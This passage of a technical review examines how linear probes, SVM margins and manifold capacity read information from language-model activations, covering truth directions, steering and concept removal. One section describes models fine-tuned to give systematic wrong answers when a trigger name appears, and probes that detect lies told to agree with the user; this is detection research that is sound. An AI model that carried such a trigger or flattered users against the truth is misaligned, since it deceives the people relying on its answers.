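The hard-margin SVM uses the same signed points. *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (Ramdas and Peña, 2014) proves that if the plane must pass through the origin, the margin is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the signed points. If the plane may have an offset, the SVM instead finds the nearest pair of points, one in each class's convex hull (*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, 2017), and the margin is half the distance between them.

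Margin and capacity can change independently. The first row below shows the signed points from the earlier four-point example.

| Signed points | Margin | N* | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (4, −1) | 1.41 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| (0.1, 0.1) and (4, −1) | 0.14 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| (1, 1) and (4, −3) | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.1 |

Moving one point towards the origin reduces the margin tenfold but leaves N* unchanged, because the cone depends only on the directions of the points. Swinging the far point outwards hardly affects the margin but widens the cone.

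*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov et al., 2026) describes capacity theory as an average-case counterpart of the SVM. The SVM finds the best plane in the full space, whereas capacity measures how well the classes separate across many random projections. Its counterparts to support vectors are called anchor points, and they change with t.

Polo and colleagues prefer capacity partly because it does not require training a classifier. Capacity avoids the need to choose a penalty, optimiser and stopping rule, but so does a hard-margin SVM. Both depend on how the coordinates are scaled, and both treat every label as correct. Capacity also depends on the position of the origin, as does an SVM without an offset.

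### Capacity in vision networks

The capacity measure comes from theoretical neuroscience. A linear classifier can separate random labellings of up to about two points per dimension. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) recounts how researchers then asked what happens if each point is replaced by a set of responses, called a manifold. One manifold might contain a network's activations for many pictures of dogs, and another those for many pictures of cats. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) worked out the theory. The review *Neural population geometry* (2021) summarises the resulting capacity as the critical number of separable manifolds per neuron.

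Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured capacity across the layers of image-recognition networks. They used 50 object classes from ImageNet and recorded 4,096 units at each layer. They considered random labellings that give every image in a class the same label, and looked for the smallest number of dimensions at which half of these labellings are separable. Capacity is the number of classes divided by that number of dimensions.

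With M images per class, this capacity should lie between 2/M and 2. It is 2 if every image of a class produces the same activation, and 2/M if the images are no more alike within a class than between classes. For two classes of 128 points, the lower bound is 2/128, which matches the baseline for the Boolean task.

In AlexNet, capacity was close to the value for random points at the pixels and about ten times that value by the last layer. Each class's effective number of dimensions fell from over 80 in the early layers to about 20, and its radius, relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, fell from over 1.4 to 0.8. There was very little improvement in an untrained network, and none when the images were shuffled among the classes. When Cohen and colleagues projected the activations onto random dimensions and tested directly whether the classes were separable, the results agreed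 well with the theory.

Polo and colleagues apply the measure to a Boolean task that has two classes and one fixed labelling, so the capacity describes a single distinction, such as whether node 11 is true. Cohen and colleagues averaged over many ways of sorting 50 objects into two groups, so a high capacity meant that the network had made the objects easy to sort in general.

### Capacity falls while accuracy stays high

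At layer 20, the capacity for a node's answer rises as the model writes the node's inputs and peaks just before it writes the answer. It then drops quickly to near the random baseline. When the model reaches the parent node, which depends on that answer, capacity rises to a second, lower peak. The same pattern appears in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and in the eligibility task, including the versions written in ordinary sentences.

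The SVM's held-out accuracy also peaks when the model computes the node, but it diverges from the geometry by staying above 90% while the model works on the next two nodes. The logistic probe behaves in much the same way. With so few points, only held-out accuracy is informative, and the choice of loss made little difference to it.

Polo and colleagues then mapped capacity by layer and token, averaged over all nodes. At the header and logic tokens, capacity begins to rise in layers 13 to 15. At the result token, it rises strongly at every layer. While the model works on the next node, capacity for the previous answer stays raised in the early layers, drops sharply in layers 13 to 15, and remains low through the last layer. The corresponding maps for the two classifiers show a similar rise but a much weaker decline that becomes pronounced only later.

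At that stage, a researcher would therefore easily find the answer in layers 16 to 32 with either classifier, but would barely detect it with the capacity measure.

### Masking the intermediate values

Polo and colleagues tested whether the second peak arises only because the model is about to copy the children's values into the logic line. They had Ministral write the line without the True or False values, for example as "[05] and [06]". The children's capacity still rose, with no significant difference from the normal runs.

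In a stricter version, the model filled the logic line with asterisks, using the same number of tokens as the original expression. The children's capacity still rose while the model solved the parent. Accuracy and capacity were both lower for nodes nearer the root of the tree. Masking the logic lines for the two groups and the final decision in the eligibility task gave the same rise, and the model got all 256 of those cases completely right.

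These runs are good evidence that the second peak does not merely anticipate the text of the logic line. They do not show that separable children are functionally necessary for computing the parent, which Polo and colleagues say the result "confirms", because the masking removed text and left the children's separability in place. The children's own result lines also remained visible, so the model still had a written record of their values.

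### Directions and attention

The hard-margin SVM's direction also shows where in the space a node's answer is encoded. Polo and colleagues compared these directions by their cosine similarity.

- At the result token, all the nodes have similar directions, presumably because the model is about to write True or False.
- At the logic token, the nodes whose inputs are constants share a direction, but the directions of the higher nodes are mostly orthogonal.
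- When the model recalls two children to solve their parent, all the left children share one direction and all the right children another. These two directions point slightly away from each other.
- The direction for a node when the model solves it is mostly orthogonal to its direction when the model recalls it.

The shared directions for left and right children are the most informative of these results. They suggest that the model applies the same procedure throughout the tree, with one slot for each input. Accidental features of the training examples are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

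The orthogonal directions are weaker evidence. A hard-margin SVM fitted to 256 points in 4,096 dimensions can point far from the true direction, especially when the signal is weak. If two fits are each 72° from the same true direction and their errors are independent, the cosine between them is about 0.1. Refitting on different subsets of the expressions would show how much of the orthogonality comes from such errors.

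Transformers use attention to copy information from earlier tokens, and Polo and colleagues examined it to study how an answer becomes separable again. For each pair of nodes, they took the highest attention weight from any token in one node's logic line to any token in the other's result line. The model attended strongly from a node's logic line to its children's results. Among these parent-child pairs, the attention weight had a correlation of 0.723 with the child's capacity at the end of the parent's logic line.

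Polo and colleagues infer both that attention restores the separability and that the model attends more to answers that are already separable. The first inference fits their measurement better, because they measured capacity at the token that receives the information. But anything that makes a child relevant could raise both attention and capacity. Also, the highest weight over many heads and tokens shows only that some head attended strongly, not what it copied.

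### Retention and readiness

Polo and colleagues propose that high accuracy indicates retention, meaning that the activations still encode the information. High capacity indicates readiness, meaning that the activations are arranged so that the network can use the information in its next computation. In their account, the model clears its workspace after each step and retrieves earlier answers as needed, a process they call dynamic manifold management.

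A simple calculation shows that one fading signal could produce the same divergence. Suppose the activations have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates, and the two class means lie at distance a on either side of the origin. The approximate values for 256 activations are below. The accuracy is for a mean-difference readout, which is almost the same as the hard-margin SVM in this setting.

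| a | Held-out accuracy | SVM margin | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.0 | 0.016 |
| 2.5 | 91% | 4.7 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 5.7 | 0.020 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 8.9 | 0.030 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 16.5 | 0.057 |

If a falls from 16 to 4, capacity loses about 90% of its excess over the baseline, while accuracy hardly changes. Even at 91% accuracy, capacity is barely above its value for random labels. The SVM's margin falls along with capacity, so comparing margins might have revealed the same pulse without a new measure. Real activations are much less uniform than this, so the numbers are only illustrative. But accuracy above 90% with capacity near baseline does not require two different states of information.

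This does not refute the readiness interpretation. A weak signal may be harder for later layers to use, because they have to separate it from everything else in the activation. Results from Chou and colleagues suggest that geometry contains information that accuracy misses. They trained image networks that had nearly the same accuracy on familiar classes but differed greatly in how well their activations could be used to classify new ones. Geometric measures predicted this difference far better than accuracy did. Yet low effective dimension, which on its own raises capacity, went with worse performance on the new classes, so greater separability for one task does not guarantee greater usefulness in general.

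The word "retention" can also mislead here, because a transformer builds a new residual stream for every token. If a probe can read an answer two nodes later, attention has copied the answer, or something correlated with it, from earlier tokens. Those earlier activations remain available throughout, so a low capacity at the current token need not make the answer less available to the next step.

Polo and colleagues suggest that capacity falls because the model rotates the information out of the subspace it uses for computation. Rotating all the activations together cannot lower capacity, because the random vectors in the definition of N* have no preferred direction. For capacity to fall, the difference between the classes must shrink relative to the other variation, or move into directions where that variation is larger.

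Their argument about limited space is also uncertain. They estimate that the activations vary in only about ten dimensions at any time, and argue that keeping every intermediate answer separable would quickly use up the residual stream. But 31 answers would need at most 31 of its 4,096 dimensions. It seems more plausible that old answers fade to avoid interfering with new ones than because dimensions run short.

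### Sample size and scope

The calculation of N* uses all 256 signed points, so it doesn't test whether a plane that separates them would also work on a new example. Cohen and colleagues expected capacity and generalisation to depend on similar geometric properties, but left the relation between them for later work. Comparing capacity with the random baseline shows whether the labels are related to the activations, as a control task does for a probe, but the probes' held-out accuracy is better evidence that an answer can be read from a new expression.

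Capacity also depends on the number of examples. With 512 randomly labelled expressions instead of 256, the baseline would be 0.008. The capacity of well-separated classes would fall much less, because new points would mostly land inside the cone that the old ones span. Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by dividing capacity by its value for unstructured points, and for some of their image sets they added samples until it stopped changing. Repeating the Boolean experiment with more expressions would show whether the low values between the two peaks are at baseline or only close to it at this sample size.

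Polo and colleagues acknowledge that Boolean logic lacks the ambiguity of natural language, and that the pattern may not carry over to less structured problems or to models with 70 billion parameters or more. The free-text eligibility runs reduce the first concern somewhat, but the largest model tested has about 20 billion parameters. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues found that during mathematical reasoning, activations for different steps become easier to tell apart in deeper layers. Their finding concerns which step the model is on, not the value of an earlier answer, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the fall in capacity.

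They also note that capacity detects only linear structure, and the model might store intermediate answers in a nonlinear form. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) extends the theory to nonlinear readouts that depend on context, which could help test this. In the present data, though, linear probes can still read the answers after capacity has dropped, so there is no need to suppose that the information has moved into a nonlinear form.

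### An experiment that could decide between the readings

All the evidence for readiness is correlational, including the order of events. To test it, a researcher would have to change capacity while keeping accuracy high, then check whether the model still computes the parent correctly.

The runs with a fully masked logic line are best for this, because the model cannot reread the children's values there. At the parent's logic and result tokens, one could shrink the difference between the average activations for a true and a false child until capacity is near its baseline but a newly fitted probe still scores above 90%. The change would have to cover all the layers from about 13 onwards, so that attention could not restore the difference in a later layer. A change of the same size in an unrelated direction would serve as a control. If readiness matters, the first change should make the parent's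 answers much less accurate, and the control should leave their accuracy unchanged. If the answers stay correct after both changes, high capacity accompanies the computation but is not necessary for it.

A researcher could test whether the model uses the SVM's direction by moving the activation along it, from the side where a child is true to the side where it is false, and checking whether the parent's answer changes as the logic requires. The answer should always change for "xor", but for "and" only if the other child is true, and for "or" only if the other child is false. General disruption of the model's computation would not produce this pattern. Repeating the swap two nodes after the child was solved, where probes can still read the child's value but capacity is low, would show whether the remaining information affects the model's later computation.

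## True and false statements read in different directions

The swap proposed above moves an activation along the hard-margin SVM's direction, which assumes that the network encodes the child's value in that direction. Accuracy alone does not justify this assumption, because a readout can classify almost every example correctly and still point 45° away from the feature it detects. The two directions can differ because the readout's weights also have to cancel other variation in the activations.

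Much of the evidence comes from research on how models represent truth. Some researchers want to detect false statements, while others want a direction they can add to a model's activations to change what it treats as true. The best readout for one purpose often works poorly for the other.

### Why the best readout tilts away from the feature

Suppose activations have two coordinates. A true statement shifts the activation by (1, 0), and a false one shifts it by (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as the statement's length, moves the activation along (1, 1) by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 0.01. On a plot, the true statements form a long thin band that rises to the right, and the false statements form a parallel band two units to its left.

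The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean-difference readout points along (1, 0), the direction of truth. But its score is the first coordinate, which is truth (±1) plus the unrelated feature, whose standard deviation is about 1. The unrelated feature flips the sign of the score for about 16% of statements, which limits accuracy to 84%.

The direction (1, −1) subtracts the second coordinate from the first. The unrelated feature adds the same amount to both, so it cancels, leaving truth plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.14. Each class average is now seven standard deviations from the boundary, and the readout makes less than one error in a trillion. The second coordinate has the same distribution for true and false statements, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. The readout uses it only to cancel the unrelated feature in the first coordinate.

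To find the best direction in general, write δ = μ₊ − μ₋ for the difference between the class averages and Σ for the covariance matrix within each class. A readout w separates the average scores by w·δ, and the variance of its scores within a class is wᵀΣw. If the classes are normal with the same covariance, the most accurate readout maximises

(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The gradient of this ratio is zero when Σw is a multiple of δ, which gives

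w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In the example, Σ has 1.01 on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, and δ is (2, 0). The formula gives (100.5, −99.5), which is 44.7° from the direction of truth. A logistic probe gives the same direction if it has enough data. A hard-margin SVM fitted to a few hundred of these points gives nearly the same direction, because the points form two parallel bands and the gap between them is widest when measured at right angles to the bands.

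### Recovering the feature's direction

Neuroscientists met this problem when they fitted linear readouts to brain recordings. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, pointed out that a sensor can receive a large weight even if it records nothing of the signal of interest, like the second coordinate here. They distinguish the weights, which extract a feature, from the feature's pattern, which is how the recording changes when the feature does. Their correction multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data:

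pattern ∝ Σw

Multiplying the best readout by Σ cancels the Σ⁻¹ and gives back δ. In the example, it turns (100.5, −99.5) into (2, 0). Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data rather than the covariance within each class, but for the best readout this changes only the length of the result. The pattern is then the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score, so there is no need to build a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

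The correction assumes that the readout is close to the best one. The mean-difference weights (1, 0) already point exactly along the truth direction, but the correction changes them to (2.01, 1), which is 26° away from it. A strong L2 penalty moves a logistic probe towards the mean difference, so correcting such a probe can also give a wrong direction. If the activations are available, computing the mean difference directly is simpler and safer.

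Neither method helps if the other feature is correlated with truth. Suppose the unrelated feature averages +0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, perhaps because the true statements in the dataset are longer. The class averages become (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and the mean difference now points 18° away from the truth direction. The best readout barely moves, because it already cancels the unrelated feature. So the mean difference recovers a feature's direction only if every other feature has the same average in both classes.

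### The comparison on true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark used a similar picture to explain why a logistic probe may miss the direction of truth, then compared readouts on real statements. They used the sentences about cities and Spanish words, 1,980 comparisons of the form "x is larger than y", and as many with "smaller". They also included negated statements, pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and three less tidy collections from earlier work.

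They fitted each readout to one or two datasets and tested it on the others. In the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the mean difference transferred about as well as the logistic probe, but it did worse in the 7-billion model. In both larger models, every kind of probe trained on both forms of number comparison correctly labelled more than 95% of the Spanish-word statements.

Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separate in one direction for "larger" and in the opposite direction for "smaller", so a readout fitted to one form may label true statements of the other form as false and false ones as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separate in the same direction for both forms. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models represent features that correlate positively with truth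 in one dataset and negatively in another, and that training on both datasets makes these features cancel out.

They applied the Σ⁻¹ correction only when testing on held-out statements from the training dataset, and the two-dimensional example shows why. If the unrelated feature moves new activations along (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), its effects add up in the tilted readout instead of cancelling, and the readout's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 69%. The mean difference still scores 84%.

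The readouts differed much more when Marks and Tegmark intervened on statements about Spanish words, which they did both from false to true and from true to false. A score of 0 again means no effect, and 1 means a complete effect.

| Training statements | Readout | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
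| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | Logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |

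In the smaller model, which has 13 billion parameters, the mean-difference direction had a larger causal effect than the other readout in every comparison, usually by a wide margin. In the larger model, its effect was modestly larger when the intervention went from false to true, and the two readouts were about equal when it went from true to false. The evidence that mean-difference directions have larger causal effects therefore comes mainly from the smaller model.

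Part of the gap comes from the length of the shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. For a direction at an angle φ to the mean difference, the required shift is cos φ times the distance between the two averages, or 31% of that distance at 72°. If the network read truth with the same weights as the logistic probe, this shorter shift would still have its full effect. The low scores are therefore evidence that the 13-billion-parameter model does not read truth that way, but a longer shift in the same direction might have worked better.

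A large causal effect does not prove that a direction represents truth either. Marks and Tegmark also fitted readouts to text with no factual content, labelled by whether its last token was the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. These readouts did worse than guessing on some true/false datasets. Yet the mean-difference direction from this text had a causal effect score of 0.70 from false to true in the 13-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.77 for the direction fitted to the cities dataset. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish-word statements, so changing either could produce the same answers. The negated versions would be a better test because the correlation there is −0.89.

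### Models trained to err on cue

A truth probe is most useful when a model's output is wrong even though the correct answer can be read from its activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) creates this situation by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly if the prompt contains "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, models are trained to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit is one too high.

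They trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe trained to predict Bob's own answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts had 0.87. Mallen and colleagues report how much of this gap each method recovered:

| Readout | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.69 |
| Logistic | 0.68 |
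| Σ⁻¹ times the mean difference | 0.60 |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | 0.72 |
| Logistic on contrast pairs | 0.75 |

For the contrast pairs, the model processed each question once with each possible answer appended, and the probe received both activations. All five readouts still mostly gave the correct answer when the model did not.

The covariance correction did worst, as one would expect if Bob's hard questions vary in different ways from Alice's easy ones. The difference between the first two rows is too small to matter, particularly because Mallen and colleagues gave every logistic probe the same L2 penalty. When they fine-tuned all the models' weights instead of a small set of added ones, the logistic probe scored higher, at 0.63 against 0.57. But in their interventions, mean-difference directions affected the models' output far more than logistic ones did.

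### Why the mean difference is a safe direction to add

Nora Belrose, one of Mallen's co-authors, gave a mathematical reason for this in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. If later layers of the network compute a truth score with some unknown weights β, and this score predicts the labels better than always giving the same answer, then β·δ must be positive. Adding the mean difference δ therefore always moves the network's score in the intended direction.

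The proof is by contradiction. If β·δ were zero or negative, true statements would score no higher on average than false ones. With a convex loss such as the logistic or hinge loss, replacing every score by its class average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages by the overall average cannot raise it either, because this can only raise the scores of true statements and lower those of false ones, or leave them unchanged. The result is a constant prediction with an expected loss no higher than the readout's, so the readout would be no better than a constant, contrary to assumption.

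No other direction has this guarantee. In the two-dimensional example, a network could read truth with the weights (1, 3), which are only 60% accurate but still better than guessing. Adding (1, 0) to the representation raises this readout's score by 1, but adding the accurate probe's direction, (1, −1), lowers it by 2.

The guarantee is for the worst case and covers only the sign of the effect. A network that reads truth well might use weights close to (1, −1), and then a step along (1, −1) has about 1.41 times the effect of an equally long step along (1, 0). The theorem also assumes that the later layers respond linearly. It explains why the mean difference is a sensible first choice when β is unknown, but it doesn't imply that the mean difference will perform best in every experiment.

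### How many directions can read truth

Even random directions can do well on some truth datasets. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) examined contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels by seeking one that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so its evaluation reverses all the predictions if accuracy is below 50%. Roger applied the same rule to probes with random, untrained weights, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

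By a rough calculation, random probes would reach that figure if truth accounted for half of the total variance in the activations and the other half were normal noise spread over many directions. Along a random direction, the distance from a class average to the boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise, would then follow a standard normal distribution. With the better sign chosen for each direction, accuracy would average exactly 75%. High accuracy from random probes therefore suggests that truth, or something correlated with it, causes a large share of the variation in the dataset.

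Roger also ran the search repeatedly, each time requiring a direction at right angles to all the previous ones. Accuracy decreased only slightly over 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, it fell from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. By Belrose's theorem, every such direction that predicts better than a constant has some component along the mean difference, and projecting out the mean difference reduced accuracy to about 50%. The 20 probes therefore each captured part of the same shift.

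One of the method's authors replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. The author also argued that 20 directions are equivalent for practical purposes if they sort statements in the same way. That is reasonable for a detector, at least on statements like those already tested, but not for interventions, because adding one vector to an activation moves it to a different place than adding a perpendicular one.

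Roger recommends using random probes instead of guessing as a baseline, and Mallen and colleagues adopted the idea. Like a control task, this baseline makes an accuracy of 80% look less impressive, but it randomises the probe's weights rather than the labels.

### A max-margin probe with a third class

The probes described so far classify every statement as true or false, so they have no class for a statement about a city the model has never encountered. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third class, "neither", whose examples are statements about invented cities, medicines and words. The paper's probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), is built from support vector machines.

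Most truth probes read only the last token's activations. sAwMIL uses the activations of every token and selects the informative ones. It first fits an SVM, assuming that each statement in the target class has at least one token on the positive side. It then labels the highest-scoring tokens as positive if they are in the part that makes the statement true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Finally, it fits an ordinary SVM to the relabelled tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained one probe per class to separate it from the other two, then combined the three scores into probabilities.

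They tested it on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the last token, sAwMIL and an ordinary three-class SVM did much better than the mean difference and two other binary methods, which often confidently labelled invented statements as true or false. When the readouts used every token, the ordinary SVM became less accurate but sAwMIL did not. sAwMIL also transferred best to other topics. The comparison favours the three-class probes, though, because the binary ones were trained without any "neither" statements.

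The intervention results seem to contradict Marks and Tegmark. sAwMIL's direction had the largest effect, at 0.439, and the mean difference had the smallest, at 0.155. TTPD, which fits separate directions for truth and for whether the statement is negated, had an effect of 0.411. The ordinary SVM had the second-smallest effect, so a wide margin by itself does not explain sAwMIL's larger effect.

These numbers come from a different test than Marks and Tegmark's, which shifted activations at the end of a finished statement and had the model label it true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted the activation just before the answer, after "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more the probability of the correct ending changed than that of a random one. A mean-difference direction fitted to the ends of complete statements may not be the right one before the model has produced the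 ending. Their measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that made correct endings less likely would score just as high. Still, the results show that the mean difference does not keep its advantage in every kind of intervention.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that truth and falsehood are not exact opposites in the models, because the directions for "true" and "false" have a cosine above −1. The third class, invented statements, could produce this result by itself, because both directions also have to point away from it. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, −2). Truth and falsehood are exact opposites here, but the mean-difference direction is (1.5, 1) for true statements against the other two classes and (−1.5, 1) for false ones, and the cosine between them is −0.38. Invented statements may differ from the rest simply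 because they contain strange names.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used sAwMIL only as a detector, treating a statement as a model's belief if the probe labelled it true. To measure how stable a belief is, they put it after other statements the model does not reject, in the form "Given x, P", and counted how often the probe's probability for "true" stayed above a threshold. In 83.3% of model-topic combinations, less stable beliefs moved more on average when a user challenged them, even among beliefs that started out equally probable.

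Every part of this measure depends on the probe, including the list of beliefs and the threshold, so Dies and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordinary SVM and a mean-difference probe. The link between the measure and the models' behaviour in conversation is useful evidence even if the probe's direction has no causal role.

### Comparing directions by their scores

Two probes can score examples similarly even when the cosine between them is low, and probes with nearly equal cosines to the best readout can differ greatly in accuracy. In the two-dimensional example, (1, 0) and (0, −1) have cosines of 0.71 and 0.70 with the best readout. The first is 84% accurate, but the second does no better than guessing because it reads only the coordinate that has no information about truth.

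The covariance-weighted cosine mentioned earlier, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, avoids this problem. With Σ now standing for the covariance of all the test data, it is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the scores that u and v give to the same activations. In the example, it is 0.71 for (1, 0) and exactly zero for (0, −1).

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used the measure to study how truth probes transfer between topics and kinds of lying in Llama-3.3-70B. They measured each probe's similarity to a probe trained on the target dataset. A linear fit on this similarity explained 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC on the target, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

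In the later paper on the measure, Ying and colleagues extended the test to two smaller models, more layers, and datasets on gender and general language tasks. The line always explained at least 93% of the variation, whereas with the ordinary cosine it explained as little as 6%. They also proved that the relation is nearly straight when the scores are normally distributed and the classes are balanced. Both AUROC and the similarity are S-shaped functions of the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, and their curvatures nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other. The slope is about 0.56, so a similarity of 0.71 predicts an AUROC of 0.90. The exact AUROC for (1, 0) in the example is 0.92.

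The relation weakens to 79% if the reference is a mean-difference readout, because the theory assumes that the reference is close to the best possible one. Fitting the reference also requires labelled data from the target, which a researcher could use to test the first probe directly. The measure is therefore more useful for replacing the cosine than for predicting accuracy.

High Mahalanobis similarity is little evidence that two readouts will have similar effects when added to an activation. Suppose the activations have a third coordinate that hardly ever varies. The readouts (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 5) then give almost identical scores, and their Mahalanobis similarity is close to 1. But adding the second readout to an activation moves the third coordinate far outside its usual range, with effects that are hard to predict.

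### Choosing a detector or a direction to add

The tilt helps a detector as long as new statements vary in the same ways as the training statements. A tuned logistic probe or a soft-margin SVM is then the natural choice, and the direction of its weights doesn't matter. If the new statements may differ, the mean difference is also worth testing, because it doesn't rely on cancelling other features. Diverse training data may matter more than the choice of probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on one kind of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on lies told to agree with the user, but a single probe trained on all the kinds worked well on each.

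That broad direction was the most widely applicable detector, but adding it moved the model slightly towards wrong answers. The same study tested interventions in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the broad direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and factual questions favour directions fitted to factual statements.

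A successful intervention also does not prove what a direction represents. In the note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing in a negative tone, depending on which of four numbers it is multiplied by. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

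If directions stood for concepts, a longer vector would mean more of that concept, and adding two vectors would combine their concepts. Hewitt searched for vectors that break this pattern, and one might object that a network would never use them. Hewitt replies that an average over thousands of activations is odd too, and invites critics to define what makes a vector natural. The experiments show that such vectors exist, but they don't show that mean-difference directions behave the same way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

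A shift from one class average to the other is less prone to this problem, because the data determine its length and it ends near activations the network normally produces. The mean difference is therefore still the best starting point for an intervention on truth, provided the dataset balances other features. Researchers could test it at several strengths and on negated statements, where true statements can be improbable and false ones probable. This would show whether it changes the model's representation of truth or a feature that usually correlates with it.

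## Removing a concept with a max-margin probe

Researchers can test whether a network responds to a direction by adding it to an activation. They can also delete the direction and check whether the network gets worse at its task. Several methods find the direction by training a probe, so they also delete part of any other feature the probe relies on. A hard-margin SVM can rely on another feature even when the concept alone separates the labels perfectly.

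### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove information such as gender from activations. The method repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept, and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result ŵ.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (ŵ·x)ŵ, which sets its component along ŵ to zero.

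The procedure removes the concept in rounds and stops when a newly trained classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label. For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension. One round is rarely enough, because other directions usually predict the concept too.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector. They used a linear SVM with an L2 penalty to tell words associated with men from words associated with women. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 54.4% after 10 rounds and 49.3% after 35. Deleting 10 hand-picked directions instead, such as "he" minus "she", reduced accuracy to 80.7%.

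After the 35 rounds, a small neural network could still recover the gender association with 85.0% accuracy, but another nonlinear classifier, an SVM with a radial kernel, did no better than guessing. One nonlinear classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting it. They worked with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. To test whether BERT uses parts of speech, they deleted that information from the activations at one layer with INLP, ran the remaining layers on the altered activations, and measured how much worse the word predictions became. Almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy, so they compared the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

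"Amnesic Probing" used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to delete properties from a model's representations, and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much deleting that property hurt the model's predictions. If deleting a concept hurts the predictions more than deleting random directions does, researchers using this method infer that the model used the concept. That inference is sound only if INLP deletes the concept and nothing else the model needs.

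### Why the probe uses a second feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can fail this requirement even under ideal conditions. They distinguish the concept, which the researcher wants to delete, from the main task, which the network should still be able to do. Their central lemma makes three assumptions:

- The activations are fixed, and some coordinates encode only the concept while the rest encode only the main task.
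- The concept coordinates alone separate the concept labels perfectly.
- Among the training points nearest the boundary of the best concept-only classifier, the main-task coordinates also separate the concept labels.

The activations are centred so that the boundary passes through the origin. By the lemma, a hard-margin probe for the concept then gives some weight to the main-task coordinates, although it could reach 100% accuracy without them.

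The proof starts from the concept-only classifier w with the widest margin, scaled so that the nearest points score 1. By the third assumption, some main-task direction separates these nearest points. Now turn w by a small angle θ towards that direction without changing its length. The score of a nearest point becomes

cos θ + ‖w‖ β sin θ

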